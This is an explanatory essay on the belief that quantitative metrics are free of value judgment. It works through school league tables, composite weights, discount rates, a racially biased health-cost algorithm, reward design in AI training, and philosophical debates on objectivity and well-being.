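# The belief that quantitative metrics are free of value judgment

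## What it means to call a number free of value judgment

Many people regard a number as more impartial than an opinion because it comes out the same whoever calculates it, and so seems not to depend on anyone's view of what is good or important. Governments rely on this idea when they publish league tables of schools, and a version of it appears in arguments about how to train AI systems. Historians, sociologists and philosophers have disputed the idea for decades.

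England's league tables of secondary schools illustrate the dispute. Their headline measure, Progress 8, is based on GCSEs, the exams pupils sit at about 16. The Department for Education compares each pupil's result with what pupils nationally with the same test scores at the end of primary school typically get, then averages the differences over the school. A score of 0.5 means the school's pupils got half a grade more per subject than pupils elsewhere with the same primary school scores. Suppose the head of a school near the bottom of the table objects to its place, and an official replies that the ranking is just the numbers.

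The official is right about the arithmetic. But Leckie and Prior (2024), in *Report on Adjusted Progress 8 2023*, recalculated the scores from the same exam results with one change to the rule. The expected result also took account of each pupil's age, gender, ethnicity, first language, special educational needs, eligibility for free school meals (a marker of poverty) and neighbourhood. The two sets of ranks correlate at 0.88, so they are broadly similar, but 772 of a little over 3,000 schools moved by 500 places or more. Of the schools that the official measure put in the "well below average" band, 48% left it.

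A *metric* is a rule that assigns numbers to cases so that people can compare or rank them. Progress 8 and its adjusted version are both metrics. The *construct* is what people want the metric to capture, in this case something like how much a school does for its pupils. Nobody can observe that directly, so the metric relies on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the construct. The proxy here is exam grades above expectation. A *value judgment* is a judgment about what is good, important or worth trading for something else, such as "Schools should answer for the gap between their rich and poor pupils."

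Changing the proxy can reverse a ranking. The Educational Opportunity Project's *Affluent schools are not always best* compares public schools in Chicago with those in Anne Arundel County, a fairly affluent part of Maryland. Third-graders score below a second-grade level on average in Chicago and above a fourth-grade level in Anne Arundel, so a ranking by average score puts Anne Arundel far ahead. But from one grade to the next, scores rise 22% faster than the national average in Chicago and 16% slower in Anne Arundel, so a ranking by growth puts Chicago first. The project defends the growth measure by comparing schools to hospitals, which it says deserve credit for how much their patients improve, not for admitting healthy ones. Growth is still only a proxy for school quality because, as the project concedes, family resources and after-school programmes may explain part of it.

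### Three senses of "objective"

The official might defend the ranking as objective, but the word has several senses. *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (Douglas, 2013) distinguishes eight and argues that none of them reduces to another. Three matter most for metrics.

A claim may be objective because it is *true to the facts*. A room feels hot to one person and cold to another, but it has one temperature, and an objective report gets that temperature right. A method may be objective because it gives the same result whoever applies it. This is *procedural objectivity*, which some writers call mechanical objectivity. Douglas's example is a multiple-choice test: once somebody has made the answer key, marking takes no judgment, and every marker reaches the same total. Finally, a claim or a choice may be objective because it depends on no value judgment, which is *value neutrality*.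 (Douglas calls this last property "value-free" and keeps "value-neutral" for a balanced position among competing values.)

These properties can occur separately. Suppose the answer key has a misprint, so that question 12 rewards a wrong answer. Every marker still arrives at the same total, but the total is wrong. An experienced teacher may correctly notice that a pupil is guessing at words instead of reading them, when a colleague watching the same lesson would have missed it. That judgment is true to the facts but lacks procedural objectivity. The claim that electrons carry a positive charge is false, even though it has no moral or political content.

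Most of the trouble comes from numbers that are accurate and repeatable but not neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* takes an example from the philosopher Julian Reiss, who argues that measures of national income carry an ethical assumption. Under these measures, a country that buys and sells more of its goods and services counts as richer than one where households or the government provide the same things. So when a parent stops looking after a child at home and pays a neighbour to do it, national income goes up, even if the care is identical. The statisticians may have counted every payment correctly, and another team would have reached the same total, but using that total to measure how rich the country is depends on a view of what should count as wealth.

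Not every choice behind a number is a value judgment, though critics of metrics sometimes write as if it were. The height of the Eiffel Tower, 324 metres, depends on a choice of unit. Early thermometers raised a harder problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. A thermometer infers temperature from the expansion of a substance, but mercury, water and air give different readings between the freezing and boiling points of water, so they cannot all expand evenly. Investigators had to pick one, and they favoured air because air thermometers agreed best with one another. Their choice was a consequential assumption, but it involved no view about what is good for anybody. Philosophers also speak of "cognitive values" such as accuracy and simplicity, but most of them regard these as harmless to objectivity. The values in dispute here are moral, social and political, and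 a critic cannot show that a metric contains them just by pointing out that somebody chose the rule.

Douglas writes that procedural objectivity "in no way eliminates values". It takes discretion away from the person who applies the rule, but whoever wrote the rule has already decided which inputs count and where the thresholds lie. Other philosophers, including Thomas Nagel and Robert Nozick, think objectivity has a single basic meaning. Even if they are right, agreement between markers would at best be a sign of that basic objectivity, and the misprinted key shows how this sign can mislead.

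Another of Douglas's senses, *detached* objectivity, explains why these arguments so often go wrong. A person is objective in this sense if they do not let wishes take the place of evidence. An official who hears that Progress 8 contains value judgments may take this as an accusation of falsifying the figures. It need not be one, because a detached official can compute every score honestly and still apply a rule that reflects a contestable view of what schools are for.

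### A weak and a strong form of the belief

The belief that metrics are free of value judgment has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that producing the number requires no value judgment once the rule for producing it is fixed. The strong form adds that choosing the rule and acting on the result require none either.

The weak form is very nearly true, but it assumes that the rule covers every case. In 2023 some pupils had extremely low progress scores, and the Department for Education replaced these with a minimum value. Without that minimum in the rule, somebody might have to decide how to treat such pupils. Where the rule is complete, the weak form holds, and this matters in practice. The Nixon administration tied American social security payments to the consumer price index so that increases would be automatic and parties would no longer compete over them. For this to work, the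 index had to come out the same whichever party was in office, but it did not have to be neutral. The historian Theodore Porter has argued that much of people's trust in numbers comes from this sort of protection against discretion.

The strong form is much harder to defend. As Leckie and Prior report, the department argues that Progress 8 is a fair measure because it allows for differences in what pupils knew on arrival. Calling a measure fair is a value judgment, and so is Leckie and Prior's reply that it "effectively punishes" schools with many disadvantaged pupils and puts too much of the responsibility on schools and too little on government and society. Nationally, pupils eligible for free school meals make 0.69 grades less progress per subject than other pupils. That shortfall counts against the schools that teach them under Progress 8, but not under the adjusted measure, where the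 expected result is already lower. A supporter of the official measure could accept every exam mark and still reply that a league table should not build in lower expectations for poor children.

Predictive accuracy alone cannot settle which rule is the better measure. The adjusted rule predicts pupils' results better than the official one, and a defender of the strong form might say that this makes it the better measure, with no values involved. But if the statistician adds the school each pupil attends as another predictor, the predictions improve again and every school in England scores exactly zero, because the predictions now include whatever was distinctive about each school's results. Somebody has to stop adding predictors at the point where a school's responsibility begins. Where that point lies depends partly on evidence about what schools can change and partly on a view of what they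 owe their pupils.

Politicians in England openly treat the rule as a matter of policy. Until 2016 the headline measure was the share of pupils with at least five good GCSE passes, with no allowance for where they had started. Further changes to the tables are coming, according to Schools Week's *Curriculum and assessment reforms* (2026). The schools minister, Georgia Gould, has promised to "carefully monitor" the coming reforms to Progress 8 so that all pupils have access to a broad curriculum (Kenney, *DfE to ‘carefully monitor’ progress 8 reforms, minister says*, 2026). Ministers bring the aim of breadth to the exam data, and no analysis of the data could have produced it.

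Few people assert the strong form outright. More often they assert the weak form and then act as if they had established the strong one, and the dispute over metrics is largely about this step. People say "It's just the numbers" to end an argument about the rule, though it is true only of the calculation. A milder case is a Chicago Public Schools press release, *New analysis by leading education expert*, which reported that test scores in the city were growing faster than in 96% of American school districts. "The data is clear," said the district's chief executive. The data was clear about growth, but whether growth matters more than the level children reach is a separate question, and a family choosing where to live might reasonably care about both. Sean Reardon, the sociologist behind the analysis, was more careful, telling Stanford News (2017) that parents might rank communities differently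 if they did not rely on average scores, which closely track social background.

### Rewards in AI training

AI developers also have to choose rules that turn performance into numbers, and in their case the numbers directly shape the thing they measure. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries something and receives a number called a *reward*, and training then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, the behaviour is usually a written answer. The reward is a metric in the sense defined above, and the developer has to find a proxy for the construct it is meant to measure, such as helpfulness or correctness.

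One source of proxies is *rater feedback*: people compare or score the system's outputs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the rater preferred the second answer. People cannot rate every answer that a model produces in training, so developers use a large set of such comparisons to build a *reward model*, a second program that predicts what raters would prefer. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the standard assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

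P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. The chance of preferring the higher-scored answer is about 73% with a gap of 1 and about 88% with a gap of 2. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. The developer fits the reward model by finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Liu and colleagues describe this feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one rater to the next.

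An *outcome-based reward* depends on the result of an AI system's action, not on anyone's opinion of it. For example, if a system runs an online shop and its reward is the week's sales, the reward rises when sales rise, regardless of what a rater would have thought of the sales pitch.

A *verifiable reward* is an outcome-based reward that a program can check. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of asking a model for the sum of the prime numbers below 20. A program extracts the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For computer code, the check is usually a set of tests, such as whether a function meant to return Fibonacci numbers gives 55 for the tenth. Training on such rewards is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). Lambert, who belonged to the group that coined the term, recalls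 that they were going to call them "ground truth rewards". The name they chose also fits tasks like coding, where there is no single right answer because many different programs can pass the same tests. Models trained heavily with RLVR still go through a large amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Whether verifiable rewards are more objective than reward models, as developers often suggest, depends on the sense of the word. Both have procedural objectivity at the moment of scoring, because a finished reward model gives the same answer the same score whoever runs it, and so does a check that an answer equals 77, the sum of the primes below 20. But the reward model reflects the preferences of the raters whose choices shaped it, while the sum is 77 whatever anyone prefers. A week's sales can be just as easy to compute as that sum, but a developer who rewards a system for sales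 has also decided that the system should pursue them.

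## Where value judgments enter a measurement

Anyone who builds a metric, whether for schools or an AI system, makes several decisions about what matters. They choose what to measure, pick a proxy for it, decide what counts as a case, weight the components, set the period over which results count and, if the number will trigger action, choose a threshold. Evidence helps at every step, but two people can accept the same evidence and still choose differently because they care about different things.

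### Construct, proxy and cases

A university that wants to measure how well it serves its students first has to decide what serving them well means. It could mean teaching them a subject, getting them into good jobs, or making them more curious. A survey could show which of these the students want most, but the university would still have to decide whether its job is to give students what they want.

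Some constructs leave room for choice even when everyone agrees on the word. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that health is one of them, and another philosopher, C. Thi Nguyen, illustrates her view with knees in *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from the 2026 book *The Score*. An Olympic sprinter will accept pain in later life for a chance at a medal in two years. A recreational climber will put up with some pain now if the knees last into their sixties. Somebody else just wants to walk without pain for as long as possible. A doctor who has to say whether a knee is healthy needs to know which of these people it belongs to. Losing every ligament is bad for all three, so the choice has limits. The doctor could avoid it by reporting speed, pain and durability separately, and each of those might be a plain matter of fact, but combining them into a single score would again require choosing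 how much each one matters.

Evidence is more useful for judging the proxy. If the university has decided that it cares about lasting knowledge, researchers can check whether its exam results predict what former students still know five years later. But every proxy leaves something out, so choosing one partly means choosing what to overlook. Graduation rates do not capture growth in curiosity or creativity, according to the One-U Responsible AI Initiative's *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen's New Book 'The Score'* (2026), and a survey of employers would miss whatever employers do not care about.

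Somebody has to decide what counts as a case. Suppose 1,000 students enrol at a university, 700 graduate, 100 transfer and graduate elsewhere, and 200 drop out. The graduation rate is 70% if the transfers count as failures, 80% if they count as successes, and about 78% if the university leaves them out. All three figures are accurate. Which one is fair depends on whether a university should be held responsible for students who leave for a better one.

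Mennicken and Espeland (2019), in *What's New with Numbers?*, point out that measurement rests on classification, and classification on conventions that people have negotiated. Many of these conventions are as harmless as the choice between metres and feet. They mention Alain Desrosières and Laurent Thévenot, two administrators at France's national statistics institute who had to update the institute's social and professional categories. The job got them interested in where such categories come from, and they went on to help found a French school of research on the subject.

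### Weights and commensuration

Now suppose a ministry scores schools from 0 to 100 on tests and from 0 to 100 on pupils' wellbeing, and wants one ranking. School A gets 80 on tests and 50 on wellbeing. School B gets 60 and 75. If tests carry a weight of *w* and wellbeing the remaining 1 − *w*, school A leads when

80*w* + 50(1 − *w*) > 60*w* + 75(1 − *w*)

School A is 20 points ahead on tests and 25 behind on wellbeing, so it scores higher overall when 20*w* > 25(1 − *w*), that is, when *w*, the weight on tests, is more than 25/45, or about 0.56. With a weight of 0.6 on tests, A wins by 68 to 66. With equal weights, B wins by 67.5 to 65. Someone who chooses equal weights to avoid taking sides is still judging that a point of wellbeing is worth exactly as much as a point on tests.

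The meaning of a point is also open to choice. Suppose wellbeing scores across the country run only from 45 to 80, while test scores run from 20 to 100, and a statistician stretches both to run from 0 to 100 so that neither dominates. School A now has 75 on tests and about 14 on wellbeing, and school B has 50 and about 86. A leads only if tests get a weight above 0.74. A minister who had settled on 0.6 for tests would find that the winner had changed from A to B, even though neither the weight nor the schools had changed.

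The choice of weights does not always affect a ranking. A school that scores 85 on tests and 80 on wellbeing ranks above both A and B under any weights, so nobody has to judge how much wellbeing matters relative to test scores. That judgment is unavoidable only when one school scores higher on tests and another scores higher on wellbeing. Evidence can still inform it. Researchers might find, for instance, that wellbeing at 16 predicts adult earnings better than test scores do. But the ministry could use that finding to set the weights only if it had decided that the purpose of schools is to raise earnings.

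Sociologists call the general process *commensuration*. Espeland and Stevens, in *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), define it as the comparison of different entities according to a common metric. They treat it as a form of power and also ask what is at stake when people call something incommensurable. A parent who says that no exam result could make up for a child's misery is rejecting the common scale, so no change to *w* can answer the objection.

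A composite score tends to circulate without the weights used to calculate it. Mennicken and Espeland describe how indices and rankings spread far from where they were made and convey an air of precision that they may not have. A family looking at the ministry's table would see 68 and 66, but would have to look further to learn that the order depends on a weight of 0.6.

### Periods and thresholds

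Results also arrive at different times, and whoever makes the metric has to decide which of them count. An evaluation of a school that stops at the exams ignores what happens to its pupils at 30. If the evaluation does include later results, there is a further question of how much a later benefit is worth compared with an immediate one. Economists answer it with a *discount rate*, the yearly percentage by which they mark down future goods. At a rate of *r*, an amount *F* that arrives in *t* years has a present value of

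*F* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

Nguyen's example is a chocolate factory that needs $1,000 today and will return $1,100 in a year. At a discount rate of zero, the return is worth $1,100 now. At 5% it is worth about $1,048, at 10% exactly $1,000, and at 20% about $917. (Nguyen gives $880 for the 20% rate, which comes from taking 20% off instead of dividing by 1.2, but the advice not to invest is the same.) So the investment breaks even at 10% and is worth making at any lower rate.

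Nguyen says that every discount rate is a value decision and that no rate is objectively correct. This seems too strong for the factory. If the owner can borrow $1,000 at 6%, they will repay $1,060 and keep $40, however they feel about the future. The market interest rate determines most of the owner's discount rate, and their attitude to risk determines much of the rest. The claim fits public projects better, because the people who pay and the people who benefit may be different. Suppose a flood wall will prevent $1,000 of damage in 50 years. Preventing that damage is worth about $372 today at a rate of 2% and about $34 at 7%. Which rate is reasonable depends on forecasts of economic growth, but also on a view of what people living now owe to people who will live later. Economists have not agreed on a rate, but most reject zero, as Nguyen notes, because small gains added up over the whole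 future would then outweigh almost any present cost.

Finally, using a number to make a decision usually requires a cut-off. Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients will become seriously ill this year, and the clinic uses a risk score to predict which ones. A high cut-off might flag 50 patients, 30 of whom will become ill. A lower one might flag 200, 70 of whom will. With the lower cut-off, the clinic's nurses would reach 40 more patients who need help, but would also spend time on 110 more who don't. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which the score doesn't measure. Philosophers of science discuss this problem as *inductive risk*.

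### Objectivity laundering

Nguyen calls the way such choices disappear from view *objectivity laundering*. Criminals launder money by passing it through enough clean transactions that nobody can see where it came from. Similarly, when someone makes a value judgment about what counts as success or wellbeing and then builds precise calculations on it, the result looks like a plain fact.

One way value judgments enter a measurement is *burying the values*, in which the judgment enters as a number near the start and correct arithmetic builds on it. Nguyen takes an early example from the historian Mary Poovey's study of double-entry bookkeeping. The method gave merchants strict rules for processing the figures in their books, so that anyone could check the sums, but no rule for the values they first assigned to their stock, which could come from experience, guesswork or invention. People trusted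 the books anyway, because everything after that first entry was so clear.

Nguyen takes a more recent case from Theodore Porter. The US National Park Service used cost-benefit analysis to justify spending on infrastructure. Analysts could estimate fairly objectively how much local businesses would gain from more tourists, but they also had to put a price on what the visit was worth to the tourists. A 1948 analysis set this price at 12.5 cents per visitor day. This was commensuration again, since it expressed both the enjoyment of scenery and the revenue of a local business in dollars.

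A small change in that price could decide whether a project went ahead. Suppose a new road would cost $50,000 a year and bring 300,000 extra visitor days. At 12.5 cents a day, the visitors' enjoyment is worth $37,500, so the benefits cover the cost only if local businesses gain at least another $12,500. At 25 cents, the enjoyment is worth $75,000, which covers the cost by itself. Nguyen says that there was no objective basis for the figure. Estimating it, for example from how much people spend to reach the park, would be better than picking a number, but would still involve a value judgment. Rich visitors can spend more than poor ones, so a measure based on spending gives their enjoyment more weight.

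The other form is the *objectivity bait and switch*, in which a simple, objective quality replaces a complicated one that isn't objective. A student in one of Nguyen's lectures suggested that some goals are already objective, since anyone who wants to get fit and healthy can measure their weight loss. Nguyen asked when people had started to think that health meant weight loss, and the class laughed nervously. Scales measure weight objectively, but the earlier decision to let weight stand for health was a value judgment. Some of the students said afterwards that this was obvious, but that they had needed someone to point it out.

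"Laundering" suggests an intent to deceive, but the analyst who entered 12.5 cents may have been open about it. The two forms differ in how easily a critic can undo them. Anyone who finds the 12.5 cents can replace it with 25 and rerun the calculation. When weight stands in for health, there is no such input to change, so the critic has to collect different data. Critics of commercial algorithms can rarely do this, because they seldom see the data.

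### Health-care cost as a measure of need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, October 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to the data for their study of an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates at the time, tools of this kind covered about 200 million people a year in the United States.

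The algorithm took a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, and predicted the patient's total medical spending in the following year. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending automatically became candidates for the programme. For those above the 55th, their doctor received a prompt to consider it.

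The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White and nothing else. They had the algorithm's inputs and scores, and also what happened to the patients afterwards. This let them test whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups. In symbols, if *R* is the score and *Y* is some later outcome, an unbiased score satisfies

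E[*Y* | *R*, White] = E[*Y* | *R*, Black]

which says that White and Black patients with the same score go on to have the same average outcome. They ran this test with two different outcomes.

When the outcome measured was cost, the algorithm did well, in that Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

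The algorithm did badly when *Y* was health. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, and worse kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

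Both results can be true because the hospital's Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may have had more trouble getting transport or time off work. Race can also affect how doctors treat patients and how much patients trust them. Whatever the causes, Black patients received less care for the same illness, so an algorithm that predicted spending accurately would rate them as lower risks.

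Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. They tested each model on patients left out of the training data and looked at the 3% with the highest predictions.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
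| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what it was trained to find, and all had some success with the other targets. But the share of Black people in the top group almost doubled from the first model to the last. Anyone who compared the models only on how well they predicted cost would have chosen the first and had no reason to suspect a problem.

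Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable target to choose, since the programme was partly meant to save money and the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to judge the ten most widely used algorithms. The algorithm treated the two groups about equally if a hospital only wants to find its most expensive patients, but if it wants to find the sickest, the $1,801 gap shows that cost is a misleading proxy. Evidence could test the proxy only after somebody had chosen the construct, a choice that evidence could not make. The programme also rested on an assumption that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from it. A person with early diabetes might gain more from a nurse's attention than someone already in kidney failure, so a programme designed around benefit might choose different people from one designed around need.

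For some purposes, cost is much closer to what people want to measure. Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people, pays private plans in advance for the members they cover. It adjusts the payments for each member's expected spending so that plans have less reason to seek out cheap patients and avoid expensive ones, according to Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms*. Because a payment has to cover costs, cost is at least the right kind of thing to predict here. The prediction may still carry past underspending on some patients into future payments.

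The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, and it gives heart failure the same weight as an underactive thyroid. When the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses, instead of the same number of illnesses, the cost gap shrank from $1,801 to $1,144, which is still large. The count also depends on diagnosis, and people who rarely see a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses. That is a good reason to look at blood tests and blood pressure too, as the study did.

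Doctors did little to correct the scores. Among the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection within each score level, with each level's enrollment rate unchanged, would have given 18.3%. Enrolling the same number of patients, but choosing those with the worst predicted health, would have given 29.2%.

### What followed

After their analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated it on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two sides then kept the same data and training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 they were planning to include similar improvements in a later version. These figures describe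 the algorithm as it was then and may not apply to the tools hospitals use now.

The researchers also released synthetic patient records that imitate the statistical patterns in the originals, and others have used these to study what happens when a proxy is biased. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that giving a model more information can lead it to make more mistakes. In their example from policing, two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences to build up the same record there, but is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to a model will therefore improve its predictions of arrests but make it worse at identifying who will commit a crime.

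Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same thing with the health records. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and a smaller one with 128, which excluded past spending and demographic details. They then checked how well each found patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year. The smaller model found more of them at every programme size they tried, and it also selected more Black patients.

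Other researchers have looked for ways to catch a bad target early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes AEquity, a statistical tool that compares how candidate outcomes behave for different groups. Its developers tested it on only 1,024 of the patients, half of them Black, and report that it could identify which of total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions was the least biased. The tool could compare chronic conditions with the two cost measures only because someone had already chosen to include them.

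In the most recent re-analysis, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted the commercial score into a prediction of how many chronic conditions each patient would have. The average prediction was almost exactly right, at 1.35 conditions against 1.36 observed. But it was 0.78 conditions too low for a group of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, who made up a third of the records, and too high for everyone else. About half of the Black patients' records fell in that group, compared with a third of the White patients'. Within the group, the score also understated illness more for Black patients than for White patients.

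Modenesi and colleagues also trained one model on cost and another on health. Training on health instead of cost cut the difference between the errors for Black and White patients by 0.47 of a condition, leaving a gap of 0.13. The model trained on cost also overestimated women's illness relative to men's by 0.73 of a condition, while the model trained on health showed no such gap. These results describe the synthetic records and may not hold for the original patients, but they suggest that a poor proxy can be unfair in ways its critics were not looking for. Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge that an audit cannot detect a bias in the recorded outcome by checking predictions against that outcome. They could find the bias in cost only because the records included illnesses as well as bills.

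## Whether a value-laden measure can still be objective

Researchers studying the hospital algorithm could use their data to show that cost was a poor proxy for health, but not to determine what health is. This is a problem for the strong form of the belief, which holds that even choosing the rule takes no value judgment. Its defenders have replies, though, and some philosophers who reject it think a measure can contain value judgments and still be objective.

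### The argument against the strong form

The argument has four steps:

1. What counts as health, welfare or success depends partly on a standard of what is good.
2. Facts alone do not pick out one standard.
3. So anyone who settles on a definition makes a value judgment.
4. Any ranking based on that definition carries the judgment with it.

Research on well-being fits this pattern. According to Alexandrova's *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, psychologists work with three conceptions of well-being. Some treat it as happiness, meaning a favourable balance of positive over negative emotions, and ask people how they feel at various moments. Others treat it as life satisfaction and ask people to judge their lives as a whole. A third group treats it as flourishing and asks about qualities such as competence, relationships and meaning.

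Suppose a surgeon is tired and anxious most days but rates their life at 9 out of 10, while a neighbour is cheerful most days but rates theirs at 5. The surgeon is doing better if well-being is life satisfaction, and the neighbour is doing better if it is happiness. A researcher could follow both for years and learn a great deal about their moods without finding out which conception of well-being is right.

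Philosophers call ideas like well-being *thick concepts*, a term that goes back to Bernard Williams. "Cruel" is thick because calling an act cruel both condemns it and describes it as involving suffering, while "wrong" is thin because it condemns an act without describing it much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Dupré holds that scientists can often translate thick terms into neutral ones, but only with some loss, because people wanted the research for its bearing on human interests.

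Alexandrova calls an empirical hypothesis a *mixed claim* if it concerns a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, political, aesthetic or prudential value judgment, where "prudential" means concerned with what is good for the person in question. One example is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being." To support it, researchers may need data on moods, irritability and stress hormones, and they must rule out that commuters were gloomy to begin with. But the claim also depends on a view of what it is for a life to go well, which the researchers may never have considered. If they use their field's standard questionnaire, they adopt a judgment that the field's founders made.

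None of this implies that value judgments are arbitrary. Developmental psychologists consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being partly because they know what happens to orphans who grow up in institutions. The argument requires only that such facts do not by themselves settle what well-being is. It also leaves open whether there are moral facts. If there are, a person who chooses a definition of well-being can get it right or wrong, but is still making a value judgment.

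### Attempts to keep the values out

Ernest Nagel, in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, from a 1961 book, distinguished two kinds of value judgment: *appraising* judgments, which approve or disapprove of something, and *characterizing* judgments, which estimate how far something fits a recognised type. A physiologist who decides that an animal is anaemic is characterizing it, whether or not they think anaemia is bad for animals. Leo Strauss had objected that a social scientist who made no value judgments could describe everything guards did in a concentration camp but could not call it cruel. Nagel accepted that people who use words like "cruel" usually characterize and appraise at once, and that separating the two can be awkward, but he saw no reason to think it impossible.

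Nagel's distinction shows that a researcher can report a low well-being score without deploring it, but it helps less with choosing which score to use. To characterize something, in Nagel's sense, a person needs a type that is commonly recognised and more or less clearly defined. Physiologists have one for anaemia, even if the normal number of red blood cells is a little vague. People who disagree about whether the surgeon or the neighbour is doing better have no agreed type to compare them with, because they disagree about what the type should be.

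A defender of Nagel can respond by including the definition in the claim. A psychologist would then say "If well-being is good functioning over a whole life, happiness can impede it" instead of "Happiness is not always conducive to well-being." Someone who thinks that well-being is the same thing as happiness can accept the conditional sentence. Similarly, a statistician can report that if welfare means income, Norway has more of it than Portugal, without taking a position on what welfare is.

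Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose what goes after the "if". Scientists could borrow the definition of the community they study, but its members disagree, and any way of resolving their disagreement is itself a value judgment. They could repeat the study for every definition, but there is no obvious place to stop, since some traditions have held that well-being is knowledge of God or a meditative state. Or they could leave the choice to philosophers or elected politicians, but Alexandrova argues that the choices do not all come at the start. A researcher who defines child well-being partly by "healthy" parental involvement has to decide what is healthy, and similar decisions come up throughout a study. Handing over every such decision would also waste what scientists have learned about values from studying the facts.

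Holroyd, in *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, thinks that scientists should state their findings conditionally, even though this would not make science value-free. Suppose an economist asks people which class they belong to and finds that class correlates with lifetime savings. If the economist reports only the correlation, a colleague who defines class by occupation may mistakenly rely on it. Including the definition in the stated finding would let the colleague know to check. Holroyd adds that the finding would still be value-laden, because the economist's values affected the choice of definition. But that seems to show only that values affected the economist's choice of question, and Nagel never denied this.

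The conditional reading can make a finding neutral, provided the "if" covers every contested term. Holroyd discusses an objection from Ludwig that it never will, because any definition of, say, friendship uses further contested terms, and replies that removing some value judgments is worthwhile even if others remain. But the conditional reading cannot make a ranking neutral when someone uses it to make decisions. A ministry cannot justify closing a school with the statement "If good schools are those with high progress scores, this is a bad school." To act, the ministry has to accept the definition, which is the value judgment that the statistician avoided.

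A simpler defence is that values affect which questions researchers ask but not what they find. Nagel pointed out that interests guide research in every science. An economist may study free markets out of a belief in them, but a physiologist also chooses to study body temperature, and neither choice determines what the evidence will show. Alexandrova agrees about the choice of topic, but with a mixed claim the value judgment also limits which answers are possible. Researchers who measure well-being by life satisfaction cannot find that a constant complainer's life is going well, and those who measure it by mood cannot find that a tortured artist is flourishing. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Later research has challenged the finding about emotions, but if both findings are right,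 whether more money makes people better off depends on whether "better off" refers to life evaluation or emotional well-being.

Choosing a measure on the basis of values still leaves the result open. A psychologist who has chosen to measure life satisfaction may expect commuting to lower it and find that it doesn't. Alexandrova would call a mixed claim impartial if, once researchers have made the value decisions about measures, methods and standards of proof, values play no further part in whether the claim is accepted. The defence is therefore right about everything that happens after those decisions, but that supports only the weak form of the belief.

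### Inductive risk

A separate argument applies even to constructs with no built-in standard of goodness. It challenges the *value-free ideal*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's term for the view that scientists should minimise the influence of moral, political and other "contextual" values when they gather evidence and assess theories. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot do their job without such values. They have to accept or reject hypotheses, but no evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when it is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

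Some simple decision theory makes the point exact. Let *p* be the probability that the drug is safe, *A* the harm of selling it if it is toxic, and *B* the loss from destroying it if it is safe. Selling has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and destroying has an expected cost of *pB*. Selling is the better choice when

(1 − *p*)*A* < *pB*, that is, when *p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

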